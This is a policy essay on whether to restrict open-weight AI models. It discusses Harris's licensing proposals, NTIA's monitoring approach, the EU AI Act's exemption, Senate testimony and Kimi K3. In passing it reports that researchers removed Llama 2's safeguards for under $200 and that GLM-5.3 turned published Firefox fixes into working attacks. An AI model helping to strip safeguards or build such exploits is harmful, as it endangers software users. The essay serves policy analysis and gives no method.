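In October 2023, before Harris's December article, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* declared that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its more than 1,800 signatories acknowledged that open models carry risks and that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release these models, so signing did not commit anyone to opposing every restriction. The statement is a page long and offers no evidence. Stability AI's submissions argue more specifically that researchers and authorities who have a model's weights can look for vulnerabilities, study how it works and retrain it to correct a bias, while with a closed model they may have to trust the company.

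Atkinson opposes special treatment for open models but explains why researchers want them. A company can change a closed model without warning, which spoils any experiment in progress, or retire it, which prevents anyone from repeating the work. It may also keep the questions researchers send and train later models on them, so that high scores on those questions no longer mean much. Running a copy on the researcher's own computer avoids these problems. It also lets researchers see which artificial neurons respond to a particular input, which they cannot do by sending questions to a closed model. In the essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Cornell professor Artzi (2026) describes open models as a lifeline for academic research, including Artzi's own.

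Harris answers that vetted researchers and civil society groups should have a legal right to test a model after its developer has registered it but before a regulator approves its release, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. He takes the idea from the European Union's Digital Services Act. If a model might help someone make highly dangerous biological or chemical weapons, he would limit even this access and block deployment.

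One advantage over open release is that Harris's rule would also cover closed models. Researchers cannot learn about the inside of ChatGPT from Llama's weights. A regulator could also require companies to keep old versions available for study. But Harris does not say whether researchers would receive the weights or only permission to send questions, and anyone who studies a model's inner workings would need the weights. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as vetted. A student with no institution behind them, who can download an open model today, would probably not qualify. Atkinson accepts a similar restriction. The legal exemption he proposes for nonprofit research would limit access to verified researchers working at, or under the direction of, nonprofit universities.

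Some kinds of scrutiny require more than a model's weights. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want to know whether the training data included enough people like her and enough night scenes, and they would want to check the car's logs to see whether it detected her. Harris would require developers to be transparent about their training data, which would give investigators more information about that data than an ordinary open-weight release does.

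Brooks has since moved somewhat toward outside testing. In the 2025 essay he accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers of the most capable models to obtain an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons for going ahead. Harris asked for much the same evaluation, but he would let a regulator block the release if the result was worrying, whereas Brooks would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce.

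### Commercial interests on both sides

Many of the people who defend open models make money from them. Stability AI sold services to help customers adapt and run its models, so a license requirement threatened its business. Employees of Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed Mozilla's statement, but so did people with no obvious stake, such as the journalist Maria Ressa. Nvidia, whose head promoted the industry letter of July 2026, sells chips, and Artzi suggests that it benefits when many customers train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi works for Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

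Such interests can change. Brooks notes that by August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future ones closed, citing safety concerns. He admits that only a few rich companies may be able to build the most capable open models, and that these companies may share them only for a time.

Harris was too trusting of the companies with closed models. In December 2023 he praised OpenAI and Anthropic for building AI "with the interests of society at their core", and he hoped that regulation would tilt the market toward ethically focused firms. He pointed out that the heads of both companies had called for versions of many of his recommendations, even though the rules would complicate their work. He acknowledged that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had lost some of its value. He also acknowledged that a cynic might think both companies kept their models closed to control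 and profit from them, but he moved on to innovation without answering that objection.

AI Frontiers' essay reports that both companies lobbied for licensing and export controls on the most capable models, and Artzi thinks open models probably undermine the companies' very high valuations. This does not make their safety arguments wrong, as Artzi also says, but it does make their support for Harris's recommendations poor evidence that the recommendations would be fair to competitors.

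According to Nobel and colleagues, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, acknowledged in January 2025 that the company's closed approach may have put it "on the wrong side of history". That August OpenAI also released an open model, gpt-oss, followed two days later by GPT-5, a more capable closed model. A pause on Harris's terms would have held back gpt-oss and every small developer's open model, but OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-5 during the pause.

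## What governments decided, and where Harris stood

Neither the United States nor the European Union adopted the pause Harris proposed. The US government chose to monitor open-weight models and keep the option of restricting them later. The EU gave them a partial exemption in the AI Act, though Harris had urged it to give them none. He continued to argue for equal treatment of open and closed models. In July 2026, a Chinese company released a very capable open-weight model, and whether to restrict such models became an urgent question again in Washington.

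### The Commerce Department's report

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA did the study and received 332 comments, including ones from Thierer and Stability AI. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024.

NTIA asked when, if ever, the government should restrict the publication of model weights. It considered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do seriously dangerous work, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards. NTIA assessed marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

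NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought the added risk of hacking was unclear and likely to depend on the kind of attack and the attacker's skill.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* describes a choice between restricting model weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. For each risk, officials would pick something to measure, set a threshold, and decide in advance what they might do if a model crossed it. They would act only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. They could then require a license before release, limit public use of a model to its maker's servers, or make hosting sites remove the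 weights.

The previous December, Harris had asked for licenses and for duties on hosting sites, so the two lists of measures overlap a good deal. Harris and NTIA disagree about the burden of proof, which NTIA would put on the government. The agency argued that a ban would prevent researchers and officials from gathering the evidence.

NTIA acknowledges that, under this reasoning, the evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after somebody has built or released the dangerous model, and it agrees with Harris that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It therefore proposes testing closed models, which usually gain an ability before open ones do. NTIA calls the time it takes open models to catch up the "policymaking runway", and says restrictions work best during that time. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of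 the risks.

The NTIA report does not discuss Harris's proposals, but it contains some evidence about them. His proposed pause would have ended only when removing a model's safeguards was no longer much cheaper than training a similar model. The report cites researchers who removed the safeguards from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Training the smallest Llama 2 cost an estimated $300,000 or more, which implies at least $550,000 for the 13-billion-parameter version, over 2,500 times the cost of removing its safeguards.

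His size limit of 10 billion parameters also seems unreliable. NTIA notes that Llama 3 8B, which Meta released after the executive order, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. A size limit alone would cover Llama 2 70B but not the smaller model that outperformed it. Harris also had a separate performance test, which is probably better than the size limit.

### Europe's partial exemption

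The AI Act gives the maker of a general-purpose model four basic duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the exemption of open models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must publish its weights along with information about its design and use.

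The exemption is therefore narrower than the full one some companies wanted. A developer who publishes a model's design has already disclosed part of what the documentation would contain. The copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, publishing weights discloses little about the training data.

The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* that, under the Commission's guidelines, a developer also loses the exemption if its license limits a model to research or noncommercial use, or requires anyone with more than a certain number of users to get a further license.

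A separate exemption covers finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls this exemption surprisingly limited because it excludes prohibited and high-risk uses. A hospital, for example, could not avoid the rules for a high-risk system by building it on free software.

The act does not exempt models with "systemic risk", even if their weights are open. Their makers must also evaluate the models and reduce the risks they find. This part of the act is closest to Harris's demand, but it does not require a license, so developers can release a model without waiting for a regulator's approval.

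The act also covers fewer models than Harris wanted. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, though the Commission can designate smaller models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train the larger version of gpt-oss, about half the threshold. Its estimates for several leading Chinese open models of 2025 and early 2026 are similar. The larger gpt-oss has roughly 120 billion parameters, about 12 times Harris's size limit. Closed models below the EU threshold are also exempt from the extra duties, so Harris's disagreement with the EU here is about where to set the threshold, not whether to favor open models.

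### Harris before the Senate

On September 17, 2024, seven weeks after NTIA's report, Harris testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework for regulating AI. According to the transcript in Hendrix's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2024), Harris told them that he would have recommended its main elements even if he had never read it. Those elements were licensing, registration, liability and hard-to-remove marks in AI-generated material, all of which had appeared in his 2023 article.

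When Blumenthal asked about open source, Harris warned that companies had lobbied very hard for a full exemption in Europe and would probably do the same in Washington. He wanted "no exemptions to any AI laws" for open weights. His reason was still that once a company releases a model's weights, "you never get them back".

He had softened his vocabulary slightly, telling the senators that "open weights" was the clearest term for the moment and offering "unsecured" as another way to think about it. In this answer he asked for equal rules and did not mention a pause. He restated his position without naming or replying to Brooks or Thierer.

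Harris gave the subcommittee a new example, which was better than the laptop experiment. Researchers at Stanford had reported in December 2023 that a large collection of training images contained child sexual abuse material. Harris said that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, had been trained on thousands of such images. While preparing an article about it, he contacted the companies involved, and Runway ML then removed its copy from Hugging Face. He didn't claim to know whether his inquiry was the reason. Other copies stayed up, and users uploaded dozens more.

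In this case, a company tried to withdraw an open model and failed. But Harris also complained that hosting sites had done too little, and a law could require them to remove a model known to contain abuse images without requiring licences for other models. Such a law would not remove copies from private computers, as Harris acknowledged when he said such a model would live on in "hidden corners of the internet".

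Another witness, Margaret Mitchell, suggested a middle course. She was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face but spoke for herself. She described openness as a range, with the degree of access depending on the foreseeable harm. She had worked on ways to limit access to a model to people who give personal details or show that they have completed a training course. Such limits could suit vetted researchers, including some who might only be allowed to send the model questions under Harris's plan. They wouldn't stop an approved user from passing the weights on, which is probably how LLaMA leaked in 2023.

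Harris was less convincing about licenses. Senator John Kennedy asked what good they would do, and Harris compared AI developers to lawyers and doctors, who can no longer practice if they break their profession's code. His code for developers would require them to design systems that can't harm people. Howard's objection to guarantees of safety applies to that requirement. Taking away a developer's license would also only prevent new releases, because the models it had already released would stay in circulation.

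He also gave the subcommittee quotations from the heads of AI companies who had asked for regulation, and said senators should take their word for it. This fit poorly with the rest of his testimony. He had begun by saying that voluntary self-regulation does not work, and he described seeing industry lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute.

Harris had helped write two California bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839, which were then awaiting the governor's signature. He said they would make platforms remove deceptive election deepfakes. Unlike his proposals for open models, such a rule applies to the deepfake itself, whatever model produced it. Thierer recommends a similar approach, though he might well dislike these particular bills. Harris told Blumenthal that licensing, registration and liability would have to come from Congress, because California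 had too little money and too few officials to enforce them, and perhaps too much of the industry in the state.

### Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding tests. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text models, and cost 40% less. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

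The weights for Moonshot's Kimi K3 went up on Hugging Face on July 27. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, puts the model's size at 2.8 trillion parameters. Despite the "Open-Source" in that title, Moonshot calls the model "open weight", and its license has a condition that many open-source developers would reject. According to the software developer Willison (2026), certain businesses that sell access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. This condition resembles the user limits that disqualify a developer from the European exemption, so Moonshot probably can't claim it for K3.

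K3 is a hard case for Harris's plan. As Thierer's argument about foreign developers implies, an American license would not have bound Moonshot. Harris's rule for hosting sites would have had more effect, because Hugging Face is an American company. But a developer can avoid such sites. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

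K3's size makes it somewhat easier to regulate. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore have to use it through a company with a data center, and Willison counted seven providers on the day the weights came out. A government could require those companies to watch for abuse, much as Harris wanted closed labs to do. But the users he feared most, states and rich criminal groups, could still run K3 on their own machines.

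Some of the alarm in the United States was about business as much as safety. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports. Microsoft, Palantir and other companies took the opposite side in the open letter they signed that month.

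Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. If the accusation is true, it weakens Harris's claim that closed labs can control how people use their models, because Moonshot copied some of a closed model's ability by asking it questions.

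Federal policy now treats open models differently from closed ones, in the way Harris warned against. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models does not so far cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends openness by arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, a critic, answers that attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

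### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They give both the same tests, find the closed model that scored closest to the best open one, and count how many months earlier the closed model came out.

The most recent figure for how far the best open model trails the best closed ones is six to seven months, for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the result, dated October 16, 2026, for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on the group's index of hacking ability.

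The gap in general ability seems to be shorter. In May 2026 Epoch AI combined many test results into a single score and found that the best open models had trailed closed models by four months on average since January. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate in months is less exact than it sounds. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, scored about 152 in April, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153, but K2.6's uncertainty range was 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

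Government testers have found somewhat longer gaps. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in July that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. It used 70 tests of particular skills and a set of longer exercises. On the skill tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. On the longer exercises, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

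These figures do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking shrank, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, when it was about three months. K3's results don't settle whether the gap is shrinking, because it did very well in coding but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when CAISI tested its ability to exploit software flaws. That preliminary result came from one set of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than CAISI's results for other models.

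Both camps can use a gap of a few months between open and closed models to support their case. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* cites the four-month figure as a reason for Europe to invest in open models, since they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. A short gap also suggests that keeping one dangerous model closed will not keep its abilities scarce for long. People who want restrictions worry that anyone may be able to download a model with the same abilities as today's best closed model within months. The Decoder reports that AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

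Under NTIA's approach, the gap is also the time governments have to act. If officials had found the hacking skills of Opus 4.6 too dangerous for an open model, they would have had 4.3 months to test it, agree on a restriction and put it into force before GLM-5.2 came out. They would also have needed a way to bind a Chinese company. NTIA took about five months just to go from its request for comments to its report. Harris can fairly say that a government that waits for evidence will usually act too late, although the licensing he proposed would not have stopped GLM-5.2 either.

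A model doesn't have to be the best to do damage. In a report listed in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Closed models could probably do this months earlier, but their makers could at least try to detect and block anyone using them this way.
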